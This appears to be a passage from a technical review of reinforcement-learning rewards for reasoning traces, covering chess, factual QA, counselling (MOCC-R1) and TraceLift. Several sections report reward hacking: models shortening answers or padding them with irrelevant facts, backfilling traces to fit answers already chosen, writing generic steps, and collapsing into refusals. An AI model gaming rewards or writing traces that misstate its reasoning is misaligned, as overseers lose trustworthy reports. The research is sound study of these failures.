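Imitation taught the models to write orderly traces that led to their chosen moves, although most of the moves were not the best. Rewarding the move alone made the moves much better and wrecked the traces. By the end, the Llama model contradicted its own analysis more than two-thirds of the time. Adding the claim rewards repaired the traces at no cost in accuracy. (The evaluation counts an omitted win rate as an error of 100 points, so the figure of 73.2 probably reflects many missing claims as well as bad estimates.)

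The same thing happened with school mathematics. On GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B answered about 76% of the problems correctly whether or not training rewarded its intermediate arithmetic. But with those rewards, 90.5% of its arithmetic claims were right, compared with 65.8% when training rewarded only the final answer.

Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the program with a model judge, GPT-4o-mini, which rewarded chess traces for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. GPT-4o then rated the traces on a scale from 1 to 5. Those from the judge-trained model averaged 2.2, and those from the schema averaged 3.4. The judge-trained model tended to think out loud, and Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini rewarded self-questioning as if it were careful reasoning. Rewarding phrases such as "wait" could cause the same problem. But none of the four criteria measured whether individual claims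 were true, so this experiment did not test a grounding judge like the one in GRACE.

#### A schema for the cot message

The shop could write a schema of its own:

- Item: cot
- Ordered: three weeks ago
- Last tracking update: Monday
- Baby due: the 14th
- Best remedy: express replacement

A program could check the first four lines against the order records and the message. Padding, such as noting that the customer asked a question, would gain nothing because the schema has no line for it. But no record contains the best remedy, so the shop's program could grade the easy facts but not the judgement about what to offer. In chess, Stockfish makes the most important claims checkable by dependably estimating how good each move is.

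The schema also has to fit every case. A complaint about a rude driver has no tracking update, so the shop would need another form for it. In counselling, the most important thing in a client's message may be something nobody thought to put on a form, and a model trained to fill in the form would be rewarded for answers that leave it out.

### Auditing inferences about a story

A trained reward model can score inferences that no program can check. *Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 700 multiple-choice questions about what characters in short stories believe, want and feel. Its content reward comes from a version of Qwen3-4B that scores whether a trace picks up the right cues from the story, interprets them correctly and identifies the characters' goals. Other rewards cover the final answer, the order of the reasoning and its length.

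In one story, a robot that has lived only underground and has never seen the sky or a human starts to spin, and the model is asked what the robot is imitating. The fully trained model inferred that the robot could only copy something from its own surroundings, and chose a spinning mushroom. A version trained without the content reward suggested the rotation of a planet, even though its output included the fact that the robot had never seen one.

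Across eight benchmarks, removing the content reward lowered the 8B model's average accuracy from 72.7% to 70.2% and the 4B model's from 68.8% to 65.2%. When people audited the 8B model's reasoning on 80 questions, they found correct interpretations in 77.5% with the content reward and 71.3% without it. This difference of five questions is only modest support for the claim that the reward improves the reasoning itself.

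The length reward may matter as much. It penalizes repeated phrases and traces outside a set range of lengths. Without it, the 8B model's traces became about three and a half times as long, and average accuracy fell to 70.1%. Rewarding the content of a trace therefore seems likely to make it longer.

### Long factual answers

A biography or an explanation of a historical event that a user requests may have no source text to check it against. A program such as VeriScore therefore uses a language model to split the answer into separate claims, searches the web for each one, and uses a model to judge whether the results support it. The obvious reward is precision, the share of claims that are supported.

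Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) observed a flaw in this reward in their experiments at Meta, described in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Models learned to write much shorter answers, because it is far easier to state one fact correctly than fifty. Rewarding the number of supported claims as well creates a different problem, because models can add correct facts that are irrelevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is identified him as an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

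Their final reward has a term for each problem. For an answer with $T$ claims, of which $F$ have support, it is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{I}[\text{a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer}],$$

and an output in the wrong format gets −1. Take an answer with 3 claims, all supported, and one with 25 claims, 18 of them supported. The first term alone gives 0.75 and 0.69, so the short answer wins. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the second term raises the totals to 0.89 and 0.99, and the detailed answer wins. The last term is there to stop the lecture on immigration law, because a judge should prefer an answer about Leon Wildes.

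Chen and colleagues report that, across six benchmarks, precision rose by an average of 23.1 percentage points and the number of supported facts rose by 23%. A model judge still preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than half the time. All three reward terms apply only to the answer, so the reasoning can contain any number of false claims.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this method and four others. They trained for a tenth as many steps as Meta, and precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, while supported claims per answer fell from 12.1 to 10.9. They accept that such a short run can't refute the original result. More worryingly, 36% of the biographies from their version of Meta's method contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. When they discounted irrelevant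 claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that produced long answers. Chen and colleagues used VeriScore, which gives credit for such claims, in both the reward and the evaluation, so some of their gain could come from irrelevant facts. However, the judge's preferences suggest that the answers did not become less helpful overall.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by contrast, penalizes excessive length. It also uses a checklist of facts prepared in advance for each question and rewards general quality.

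The easiest way for a model to avoid unsupported claims is to decline to answer, and the reward values determine when declining scores higher than answering. KnowRL, another method in Amatya and colleagues' study, gives 2 points for a correct short answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ expects $3p - 1$ points from answering, so on this part of the reward it should decline unless $p$ is above two-thirds. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives 1, 0.1 and 0 points for the same three outcomes, so the model should answer whenever $p$ is above 10%. Amatya and colleagues found that KnowRL's training collapsed into refusals whenever they used the published code's learning rate or left out the initial SFT stage, so this method also needed some imitation for reinforcement learning to work.

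### Supported claims and used claims

A grounding check can show that the customer's message supports a claim, but not that the model used the claim to reach its answer. A model that offers every customer an express replacement can still score 1 by writing a trace about the due date in which the message supports every step.

Citations don't show that a model used the evidence to reach its answer. Pham and colleagues told the models to end each step with a reference to the passages that support it, which makes the step easier to check. But a model can settle on an answer first, then find a passage that fits and cite it accurately. Placing the trace before the answer doesn't rule this out, because the model may already favour an answer when it starts to write.

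Wu and colleagues call this habit answer-driven backfilling, and they looked for it by counting how often a trace mentions the answer options. DeepSeek-R1 often mentioned them more than five times early in its reasoning, while their own 8B model rarely mentioned them until the end. This suggests backfilling but doesn't establish it, since a model can mention the options early without having chosen one, or choose one without mentioning it. The test also doesn't work on open-ended tasks, which have no options to count. Their content reward itself depends on a kind of backfilling, because the teacher model had the correct answers when it wrote the reference reasoning.

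A grounding reward could even make a trace less faithful. The model that placed the football club in Bromma seems to have relied on that fact, and its trace included it. Under Pham and colleagues' reward, the model would score higher if it left that sentence out and still answered "Arlanda". Training can remove the sentence from the trace without removing the knowledge from the model, so a reader would see a fully grounded trace that omits the fact the answer depended on.

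## A counselling model rewarded for grounded plans that it carries out

*MOCC-R1* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a counsellor's next reply, using a single reward that checks whether the model's plan is grounded and whether its reply follows the plan. The model had first learned by imitation to write a plan and then a reply, so the experiments also measure how often imitation produces replies that match their plans.

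### Filmed counselling sessions

Most earlier collections of counselling dialogue with video or images came from television dramas, generative models or very short role-plays. The MOCC data set has about 203 hours of video from 482 counselling sessions, taken from YouTube and Alexander Street, a subscription video platform. The sessions involve 154 counsellors with verified credentials and 265 clients. Some of the clients are real, and counsellors, counselling students or conference participants play the others. The data set divides the sessions into 3,709 stretches of dialogue, each about one problem, with an average of 22 turns. The sessions are sustained conversations led by professionals, though sessions that people agree to publish may differ from private ones.

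The model receives the dialogue so far, video frames that match each utterance, and a label for the client's problem. Counsellors' utterances in the data average only about 15 tokens, and many just acknowledge what the client said or invite them to go on. Zheng and colleagues therefore keep the trace short. It contains a description of the client's state, a broad principle for the reply, and a planned action for the next turn. The principle is one of five that the psychologist Marvin Goldfried proposed as common to different schools of therapy:

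- strengthening the client's hope and motivation
- strengthening the working relationship
- helping the client notice and understand what they feel, think and do
- encouraging the client to try something new despite a feared outcome
- testing the client's expectations repeatedly against reality

### Plans reconstructed from replies

The recordings contain what the counsellors said but not why they said it, so the team had models write the missing traces in three steps:

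1. A model reads the dialogue before the reply, looks at the frames, and describes the client's state. It doesn't see the counsellor's reply.
2. The model then reads the reply, chooses the principle that fits it best, and writes a planned action that could have led to it.
3. A separate model checks whether the dialogue supports the description, the plan suits the client's state, the reply carries out the plan, and the trace avoids giving away the wording of the reply. An example that fails any check is left out.

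The first step withholds the reply, so facts that appear only in the reply, such as the depot in Leeds, stay out of the description, but the second step has no such protection.

In the paper's example, a client fears that a part of her might say it wants something she can't have. The counsellor replies that another part of her seems to be warning that she can't have it. The reconstructed plan is to reflect that another part is warning the client that what she wants may be unattainable. The verifier passed this example as free of leaked wording, but the plan is close to a paraphrase of the reply. A student model that copies such plans learns to describe its reply before writing it.

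The student is Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts images as well as text. It trains first with SFT on these traces and replies, using half of the training set, and then with GRPO on the other half, with four samples per prompt.

### The reward for the reply

The outcome reward scores the reply alone:

$$r_{\text{outcome}} = r_{\text{safety}}\,\big(0.05\, r_{\text{format}} + 0.70\, r_{\text{content}} + 0.10\, r_{\text{distinct}} + 0.15\, r_{\text{empathy}}\big).$$

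The safety term is 1 if the reply passes a safety check and 0 if it fails. A model judge first classifies the dialogue as needing no special action, questions about the client's safety, or immediate support. It then checks whether the reply provides what is needed without harmful content. A reply that fails gets no reward, even if it is good in other respects.

The content term measures similarity to the counsellor's real reply by averaging ROUGE-L, which compares word sequences, and BERTScore, which compares word meanings using embeddings. The empathy term compares how far the model's reply and the counsellor's each interpret, explore and react to the client's feelings. Similarity to one recorded reply therefore makes up 85% of the weight.

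This is an odd basis for a method meant to judge reasoning by what it does, since the Codex team rejected scoring by overlap with a reference, even for programs. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, also note that word-overlap measures such as ROUGE fail to capture therapeutic quality. A perceptive question that the counsellor did not ask could score worse than a bland sentence that uses words similar to the counsellor's.

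### Taking the weaker of two grades

A fixed judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, checks the trace using the dialogue, frames and generated reply. It is not given the counsellor's real reply or the reconstructed trace, so the counselling model can earn full marks for a plan quite unlike the counsellor's. The judge is instructed to assess whether the parts fit together, not whether it would have chosen the same response.

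It grades two relations. The first, grounded plan coherence, requires the dialogue to support the description of the client and the plan to follow from that description. The second, plan execution, requires the reply to carry out the planned action in a way that fits the principle. Each relation gets one of four grades:

| Grade | Score | For plan execution, this means |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.0 | The reply clearly does what was planned. |
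| Substantial | 0.6 | The main action is there, but brief or generic. |
| Weak | 0.3 | The reply points in the right direction, but the main action is missing or very vague. |
| None | 0 | The reply ignores or contradicts the plan. |

The consistency score is the lower of the two, and it scales the outcome reward:

$$r_{\text{consistency}} = \min(r_{\text{plan}}, r_{\text{execution}}),$$

$$r_{\text{final}} = r_{\text{outcome}}\,\big[\alpha + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{consistency}}\big], \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

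Suppose a reply has an outcome reward of 0.8, and its plan is graded 1 for grounding but 0.3 for execution. The consistency score is the lower of the two grades, 0.3, so the final reward is $0.8 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.3) = 0.52$. Averaging the grades would give a consistency score of 0.65 and a final reward of 0.66. Using the minimum stops a model from making up for an ignored plan by writing a better one.

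*Stop Summation* (2025) found a similar failure when it added up the rewards for each step of a mathematical solution. The model learned to write general thinking steps, which scored well, and never solved the problem. Scoring each step by the lowest grade from that point onward removed the incentive to add more of these steps.

Other systems for emotional support add up their scores. In *PEER*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give half a point for each of three correct reasoning steps, half a point if the reply is at least as good as a reference, and one point for the format. An output with correct steps and format but a poor reply still earns 2.5 points out of 3. Wang, Liu and colleagues recognised that the reasoning might point to comfort while the reply gives practical advice, so they had one model judge the steps and the reply together. *MIThinker* (2026), which trains a model for motivational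 interviewing, adds together rewards for the format of the model's thought, its labels for strategy and the client's mental state, and how reasonable the thought is.

The minimum also has a drawback. If the reply ignores the plan, the consistency score is 0 however good the plan is, so the score doesn't reward a good plan over a bad one. GRPO also gives the description of the client the same advantage as the reply, so a bad reply can make a sound description less probable. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), which trains simulated clients for counsellors to practise on, applies its consistency reward more narrowly, at the steps where the model makes a decision and writes the response.

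#### How much inconsistency costs

*AURAL* multiplies the outcome reward by a consistency factor, so a consistent but poor reply still receives little reward. Zheng and colleagues therefore describe the outcome reward as the main signal. But a weakly consistent reply keeps only 65% of its outcome reward, so it needs an outcome reward 54% higher to match a fully consistent reply, which keeps all of it. The reply in the example, with its final reward of 0.52, would score below a fully consistent reply with an outcome reward of only 0.6. If the samples in a group have similar outcome rewards, consistency will often determine which ones GRPO reinforces.

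Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 leaves even a completely inconsistent output with half its outcome reward. Zheng and colleagues did not compare this setting with others, but Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful GRPO*, provide some evidence on the choice. They trained models to answer multiple-choice questions about images, and had a judge decide whether the reasoning led to the answer. They tried one reward that they call additive and another that they call multiplicative. Write $R_{\text{acc}}$ for a correct answer and $R_C$ for consistency, both 0 or 1. Apart from a further term for format and for locating objects in the image, the additive reward is

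$$\tfrac{1}{3} R_{\text{acc}} + \tfrac{1}{3} R_{\text{acc}} R_C = \tfrac{2}{3} R_{\text{acc}}\,[0.5 + 0.5\, R_C].$$

This is the MOCC-R1 formula with $\alpha = 0.5$, multiplied by a constant. Their multiplicative reward, $\tfrac{1}{2} R_{\text{acc}} R_C$, corresponds to $\alpha = 0$. The first left 4.2% of outputs inconsistent, with an accuracy of 65.0%. The second left 19.6% inconsistent, with an accuracy of 63.5%. Despite the names, the result favours keeping part of the outcome reward for inconsistent outputs. (The comparison isn't clean, because the term for format and objects also had more relative weight in the second reward.)

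A third method did better on both measures, with 1.7% of outputs inconsistent and 67.2% accuracy. It normalised each reward separately within the group before adding them, and increased the weight of the consistency or grounding reward whenever that reward's average fell below a target. It might also suit counselling, where the judge's four grades and the similarity scores have very different spreads.

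### What changed with the consistency reward

Zheng and colleagues compared MOCC-R1 with a model that had the same SFT, prompts and outcome reward, but no consistency reward. A different judge, GPT-5.5, graded two relations in each output, grounded plan coherence and plan execution, and counted the output as consistent if both were at least substantial. The outcome-only model's outputs were inconsistent 43.28% of the time, compared with 11.82% for MOCC-R1. Grounded plan coherence was 84.80% for the outcome-only model and 95.75% for MOCC-R1, and plan execution was 59.92% and 89.00%, respectively.

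These rates are enough to work out how the failures overlap. In the table, a plan is sound if its grade for grounded plan coherence is at least "substantial".

| | Outcome reward only | With consistency reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plan, carried out | 56.7% | 88.2% |
| Sound plan, not carried out | 28.1% | 7.6% |
| Unsound plan, carried out | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Unsound plan, not carried out | 12.0% | 3.4% |

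Most of the inconsistency came from replies that did not follow the plan, so checking for that alone would have caught 40.1 of the 43.3 percentage points. The grounding check adds only the 3.2% of cases in which the reply carried out an unsound plan. These cases may matter most to clients, though, because the advice is based on something they never said.

#### Imitation did not connect the plan to the reply

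The model trained only by SFT was inconsistent roughly 40% of the time, about as often as the outcome-only model, even though a verifier had judged that the reply in every training example carried out the plan. The model learned to produce all the parts of such an example, but was much less reliable at making them fit together. This is the most direct evidence so far that copying good traces can leave a model with plans it doesn't follow.

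Exposure bias may explain part of it. The student learned to continue from plans that were written with knowledge of the reply, but its own plans may be vaguer or harder to carry out.

Imitation doesn't always fail like this. After SFT alone, Kim and colleagues' chess models nearly always chose the move that their own analysis favoured. But picking the highest of three win rates is much easier than turning a counselling plan into a sentence. The counselling models also seem weak. One published reply from the outcome-only model asks whether the client's health conditions occurred "due to either smoking". Some of the inconsistency may come from this model's limited ability after this training, so it would be useful to add a baseline in which the same model, before fine-tuning, is prompted to write a plan and then a reply.

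The experiments also lack a comparison that separates the effect of the check from that of reinforcement learning. The team could have sampled several outputs from the student, kept those the judge found consistent, and used them for another round of SFT. If that had worked as well as GRPO, the gain would come from selecting the student's outputs by what their reasoning does, and imitation would still be a good way to train on them.

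The outcome reward did not fix the mismatch between plan and reply, and in other settings outcome rewards have made reasoning less consistent with answers. In the image experiments, inconsistency rose from 7.4% to 26.1% during training with rewards for accuracy and format, while accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%. In *GRPO-CARE*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained with GRPO to answer questions about videos gave reasoning consistent with its answer only 57.9% of the time. They added a bonus for traces that make the answer more likely than other samples' traces do, but only if the answer is correct. Counselling has no correct answers to check against, so MOCC-R1 has to rely on its outcome reward instead.

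#### Good replies with plans that don't support them

Zheng and colleagues report that 40.08% of the outcome-only model's high-quality replies came with a plan that the dialogue did not support or that the reply did not follow. With the consistency reward, the rate was 11.00%.

These two figures are probably not a separate measurement. They exactly equal 100% minus the plan-execution rates, 59.92% and 89.00%, even though those rates cover all replies, good and bad. If the figures had been measured separately, an exact match for both models would be a remarkable coincidence.

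The team also counted poor replies that ignored a plan the dialogue supported and that could have led to a good reply. These made up 19.77% of the outcome-only model's outputs and 6.03% of MOCC-R1's. The confidence intervals imply a test set of about 12,600 replies, so chance in the choice of test cases can't explain the difference. But the intervals don't cover variation between training runs, and Zheng and colleagues report a single random seed. They also don't say how they divided the sessions between training and testing. If parts of the same session were in both sets, the test would be easier than conversations with new clients.

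### Did the replies get better?

The table compares the replies with the real counsellors' replies. Higher is better for ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The last column measures how far the emotional reactions differ from the counsellors', so lower is better.

| Training | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Emotional-reaction gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on replies only, all the data | 12.47 | 52.14 | 12.05 |
| The same, plus outcome reward | 13.86 | 51.57 | 11.47 |
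| SFT on traces and replies, half the data | 9.94 | 48.32 | 10.53 |
| The same, plus outcome reward | 11.58 | 50.85 | 9.90 |
| The same, plus outcome and consistency rewards | 14.20 | 52.56 | 13.16 |

SFT on traces and replies did worse on similarity than SFT on replies alone. The model trained on both had only half the data, so we can't tell from this comparison whether copying traces harmed the replies.

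In the last two rows, which are properly matched, adding the consistency reward raised ROUGE-L from 11.58 to 14.20, although the consistency judge never saw the counsellor's reply. Perhaps the model's plans already contained useful information about what a counsellor would say, and its replies improved once they followed those plans. But a model that wrote no plans reached 13.86, so the plans and checks gained little over rewarding the reply directly. The stronger reason to use plans is that a supervisor can read them.

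The gap between the model's emotional reactions and the counsellors' grew from 9.90 to 13.16, while the gaps in interpreting and exploring the client's feelings shrank. The consistency judge grades the plan and its execution, and neither requires warmth, so a model may learn to carry out its plans in a flatter tone. This is only a guess, because the measure doesn't show whether the model expressed too much emotion or too little.

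General-purpose models scored poorly on similarity to the counsellors' replies, with GPT-5.5 getting a ROUGE-L score of 7.90. The fine-tuned models had learned how short and informal those replies tend to be, so the score doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is a worse counsellor than an eight-billion-parameter model. Zheng and colleagues did not ask people to compare MOCC-R1 with GPT-5.5.

#### The judges and the human raters

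Qwen3-VL-30B was the judge in training and GPT-5.5 was the judge in evaluation. This is a sensible precaution, because GPT-5.5 might not reward a model that had merely learned to exploit Qwen's mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often model judges make the same errors when choosing the better of two responses. On one benchmark, the average correlation between the errors of leading proprietary models from different companies was 0.42, compared with 0.07 between such a model and a small open-weight one. Pairing an open model with GPT-5.5 therefore looks better than pairing two leading proprietary models, although Qwen3-VL-30B is larger than the open models in that study, and grading a counselling plan is a different task.

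A second judge can't correct a flaw in the criteria, though. Both judges graded the same two relations, so if a trivial plan can satisfy the definitions, both may reward it.

The human comparison gives better evidence. A clinical psychologist and two graduate students in clinical psychology compared outputs from MOCC-R1 and the outcome-only model on 300 randomly chosen cases:

| | MOCC-R1 better | Tie | MOCC-R1 worse |
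|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 75.7% | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| Helpfulness | 67.2% | 22.5% | 10.3% |
| Fluency | 53.4% | 28.6% | 18.0% |

The result for helpfulness matters most, because no part of the reward measured it directly. But the raters had to read the plans to judge consistency, and a reply that follows a sensible plan may look more helpful than the same reply on its own. Showing only the replies to a second group of raters would have been a better test of helpfulness. Zheng and colleagues also don't report how often the raters agreed or whether they knew which model had written which output.

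Human ratings are especially valuable for counselling because model judges have trouble with it. Badawi and colleagues compared four model judges with three experts with psychiatric training on 10,000 replies to mental-health questions. The models gave inflated scores. Their agreement with the experts was good on guidance and information, less precise on empathy, and sometimes unreliable on safety and relevance. Even this agreement may overstate how useful the judges are as rewards, because the study averaged each system's scores over 1,000 conversations before measuring agreement. GRPO needs a score for each reply, and a judge that ranks systems correctly on average can still often be wrong about a single reply.

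### Consistent plans that achieve little

Zheng and colleagues say that consistency between a trace and a reply does not establish that the trace caused the reply. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) makes the same point about robots, whose consistent traces can be rationalisations of actions they would have taken anyway. MOCC-R1 was trained on plans written to suit a reply, since a model that had already read the reply wrote every plan in its SFT data.

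A plan can also be grounded and easy to carry out because it requires little of the reply. In the paper's case study, a counsellor asks a client about drinking. The client says they intend to go out only twice a week but usually accept further invitations, and denies that drinking has caused trouble at work or with friends. The counsellor then asks whether the client has given up any important activities because of alcohol. MOCC-R1 instead plans to reflect back the absence of social problems, and replies that the client's social situation isn't causing those kinds of issues either.

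Zheng and colleagues present this as a success, and it meets their criteria because the plan reflects what the client said and the reply carries it out. But the reply asks nothing new and accepts the client's denial, even though the client has also described regularly breaking their own limit. The outcome-only model's question about effects on the client's health was clumsy but closer to what the counsellor was trying to find out. GPT-5.5 rated that output weak on both relations.

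Repeating what the client said is a real counselling technique, but it is also about the safest plan a model can write under this reward, because the dialogue is certain to support it and one sentence is enough to carry it out. It is also specific, so it avoids the judge's penalty for vague plans. Some evidence suggests that the model didn't just fall back on such replies, since its tendency to explore clients' feelings moved closer to the counsellors' and the human raters usually found it more helpful. Counting how often each model only repeats the client's words would test this more directly.

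The value of such a reply also depends on the turns that follow. A counsellor might reflect a denial in one turn and question it in the next, but MOCC-R1's reward scores each reply separately. *TherapyGym* (2026) has a model conduct conversations with simulated patients and scores each conversation only at the end. This can reward a question whose benefit appears several turns later, but it gives every reply in a conversation the same advantage, including those that did not follow their plans.

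## TraceLift and rewards for reasoning that helps another model

A counselling plan can be based on what the client said, and the reply can follow the plan, without the plan improving the reply. To test whether reasoning helps, a developer can generate the output with and without it and compare the results. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, turn this comparison into a reward. Their method, TraceLift, uses two models. A planner writes only the reasoning. An executor, whose weights stay fixed, reads the problem and the reasoning and writes the final program or solution.

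Gurung and Lapata's story planner had a similar setup, but its reward depended on the likelihood of the novelist's chapter. TraceLift instead runs the executor and tests its output. All of its experiments are in mathematics and programming, where such tests exist.

### One training step

Suppose the problem is to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the previous two. A training step goes as follows:

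1. The planner samples a group of traces for the problem.
2. For each trace, the executor writes a program, and a verifier runs tests on it. The execution reward $R_{\text{exec}}$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. To measure the trace's effect, the executor writes three programs with the trace and three without it. The difference between the two pass rates is the uplift $u$.
4. A reward model reads the problem and the trace, but not the program or its test results, and gives the trace a rubric score $m$ between 0 and 1.
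5. GRPO compares the rewards within the group and updates the planner.

The reward is

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{exec}} + 0.5\,m\,u.$$

In one of the paper's case studies, weaker planners tended to give the textbook recursive definition, which is correct but far too slow to run. The TraceLift planner gave a plan that keeps the last two values and updates them in a loop. The table also includes a muddled version of the good plan. The scores are invented and based on the assumption that the executor passes a third of the time with no trace.

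| Trace | Rubric score | Pass rate | Uplift | Score × uplift | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elegant account of the recursive definition | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Muddled notes that mention the loop | 0.2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Clear plan for the loop | 0.9 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The product is low for both the elegant but useless trace and the useful but sloppy one. The full reward is much higher for the sloppy trace, which still gets the whole execution reward. Han and colleagues show that, within a group, the average reward ranks traces by $(1+m)\,u$. The rubric can therefore at most double the credit for helping the executor, and GRPO will reinforce a sloppy trace that helps if the others in its group don't.

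If a trace lowers the pass rate, a high rubric score makes the penalty larger. Han and colleagues intend this, since a polished plan that misleads the executor should get no credit for its polish. But when the executor already passes every time without help, no trace can raise the pass rate, so the rubric never rewards good reasoning on these easy problems.

### Good traces and flawed copies

The reward model learns to score traces from 6,000 groups of examples, half for programming tasks and half for GSM8K problems. Each group has one problem, one good trace and several flawed copies. A program strips finished code and final answers from the good trace. To make a flawed copy, a language model then adds one type of error and leaves most of the wording unchanged.

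In programming, the error might be a missing edge case, an off-by-one count or a method too slow for the input. In mathematics, it might be an arithmetic slip, a mix-up of units or a calculation that stops one step early. In each subject, one type of flaw is padding in place of useful content. For the cot message, a good trace might include the fact that express delivery takes two days and so arrives before the 14th. A flawed copy could be identical except that it has "two weeks" instead of "two days".

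A model judge scores every trace on five criteria. For programming these are understanding of the task, quality of the plan, coherence, support for the final code, and not giving the code away. For mathematics, correct calculation replaces the last one. The reward model learns to predict these scores. It also learns to rank the good trace, with score $m^+$, above a flawed copy from the same group, with score $m^-$, through the loss

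$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\log \sigma(m^+ - m^-),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good trace pulls ahead. This suits GRPO, which also compares traces for the same problem.

On 299 mathematics problems held out of training, the reward model scored the good trace higher in 99.2% of pairs. It did so even against padded copies, which averaged 235 words across the mathematics data, compared with 50 for the good traces. But the same process planted the errors in both the training and test groups, and a planner's own mistakes may look different from planted ones.

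Han and colleagues also prompted an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to score traces with the rubric. It gave 573 of 600 traces a perfect score, so it could hardly rank them. Open-ended tasks may have the same problem because most systems for them rely on prompted judges, although those judges are usually much larger.

### Gains over rewarding execution alone

The team trained planners from three models and took each executor from the same family as its planner. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks in each subject, over three runs. "Execution only" means the planner's reward was only the verifier's result.

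| Model | Subject | Untrained | Execution only | TraceLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code | 50.5 | 52.3 | 54.9 |
| | Mathematics | 46.5 | 64.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Code | 25.8 | 32.5 | 34.5 |
| | Mathematics | 12.7 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Code | 64.7 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| | Mathematics | 71.2 | 71.5 | 72.3 |

TraceLift did better than execution-only training on every benchmark for every model, mostly by small margins. About two-fifths of the largest average gain, 4.5 points, came from SVAMP, a set of simple word problems on which execution-only training did unusually badly. That comparison used LoRA. When the team trained all the weights instead, the lead in mathematics shrank to 1.8 points. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the gains, at least for Qwen2.5-7B, whose traces late in training averaged 136 tokens with TraceLift and 166 with execution-only training.

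The team then removed parts of the reward for Qwen2.5-7B on code:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Execution only | 52.3 |
| Execution plus rubric score, no uplift | 51.6 |
| Rubric score × uplift, no execution reward | 52.7 |
| Full reward, with the prompted judge | 51.5 |
| Full reward | 54.9 |

Rewarding the planner for well-written reasoning, whether or not it helped the executor, gave no improvement over rewarding execution alone. This supports judging reasoning by its effect, but rewarding the effect was not enough without a useful rubric score. No experiment tested uplift without a rubric, but the version with the prompted judge comes close because the judge's scores were nearly constant. Han and colleagues prove that when the score is constant, the reward ranks traces in the same order as the execution reward would on average. That version should therefore have matched the 52.3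 from execution alone, so its shortfall of almost a point gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance.

Using one comparison with and without the trace, instead of three, lowered accuracy to 53.8%, and using five lowered it to 53.2%. Chance seems a simpler explanation for the drop with five than Han and colleagues' suggestion that more averaging blurs useful contrasts between traces, because their analysis shows that extra comparisons reduce noise without changing the average reward. TraceLift's consistent lead across models and benchmarks is better evidence for the method than any single result.

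### A verifier for the cot reply

To use TraceLift, the shop would have to replace the unit tests with a way to measure whether a plan improved the reply. The obvious choice is a model judge that scores replies written with and without the plan.

Measuring small improvements this way takes many replies. Suppose a plan raises the average score from 0.58 to 0.62, and the scores of individual replies vary by about 0.1. With three replies on each side, the error in the measured difference is typically

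$$0.1 \times \sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.08,$$

twice the real improvement. Reducing it to 0.02 would take 50 replies on each side, for every plan in every group. Unit tests don't remove this problem. The average uplift in TraceLift's training was only about 0.08 by the end, while the error in a single estimate could be as large as 0.41. GRPO can still learn from such noisy rewards over many groups, but a judge adds errors that don't average out. If it prefers long replies, for instance, the planner will learn to ask for long replies.

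The judge might detect smaller differences if it compared a reply written with the plan to one written without it, but this would not remove its biases. The flawed copies are easier to adapt, since anyone with good plans for customer service or counselling could plant errors in them.

### Training a teacher to explain

Researchers can also judge which traces are worth copying by their effect on another model. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) trains a teacher that receives a question with its solution and writes an explanation connecting the two. A student model reads the question and the explanation, and the teacher's reward rises with the probability the student assigns to the solution. This is a likelihood reward, like those for story plans. After training, the teacher writes explanations for about 17,000 problems, and new students learn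 from them through ordinary SFT.

A teacher that can see the solution could earn this reward by repeating it. The full reward therefore has a second part:

$$R = \operatorname*{avg}_i \log p_i + \alpha \min_i \log p_i - \lambda\Big[\operatorname*{avg}_t D_t + \alpha \max_t D_t\Big].$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the student assigns to token $i$ of the solution, given the explanation. $D_t$ is the KL divergence at token $t$ of the explanation between the teacher's predictions given the solution and the student's predictions given only the question. $D_t$ is large where the teacher writes something the student was unlikely to predict.

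In the example of the staff reply that placed the parcel in Leeds, a teacher that has seen the reply might give "Leeds" a probability of 0.9 in its explanation, while a student that has seen only the customer's message gives it 0.001. The divergence at that token is about 5.9. With the paper's settings of $\lambda = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, this divergence adds 0.018 to the penalty for a 1,000-token explanation through the average and 0.18 through the maximum. The maximum therefore keeps a long explanation from diluting the penalty for a leak.

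The table shows accuracy for students that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Traces the student copied | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
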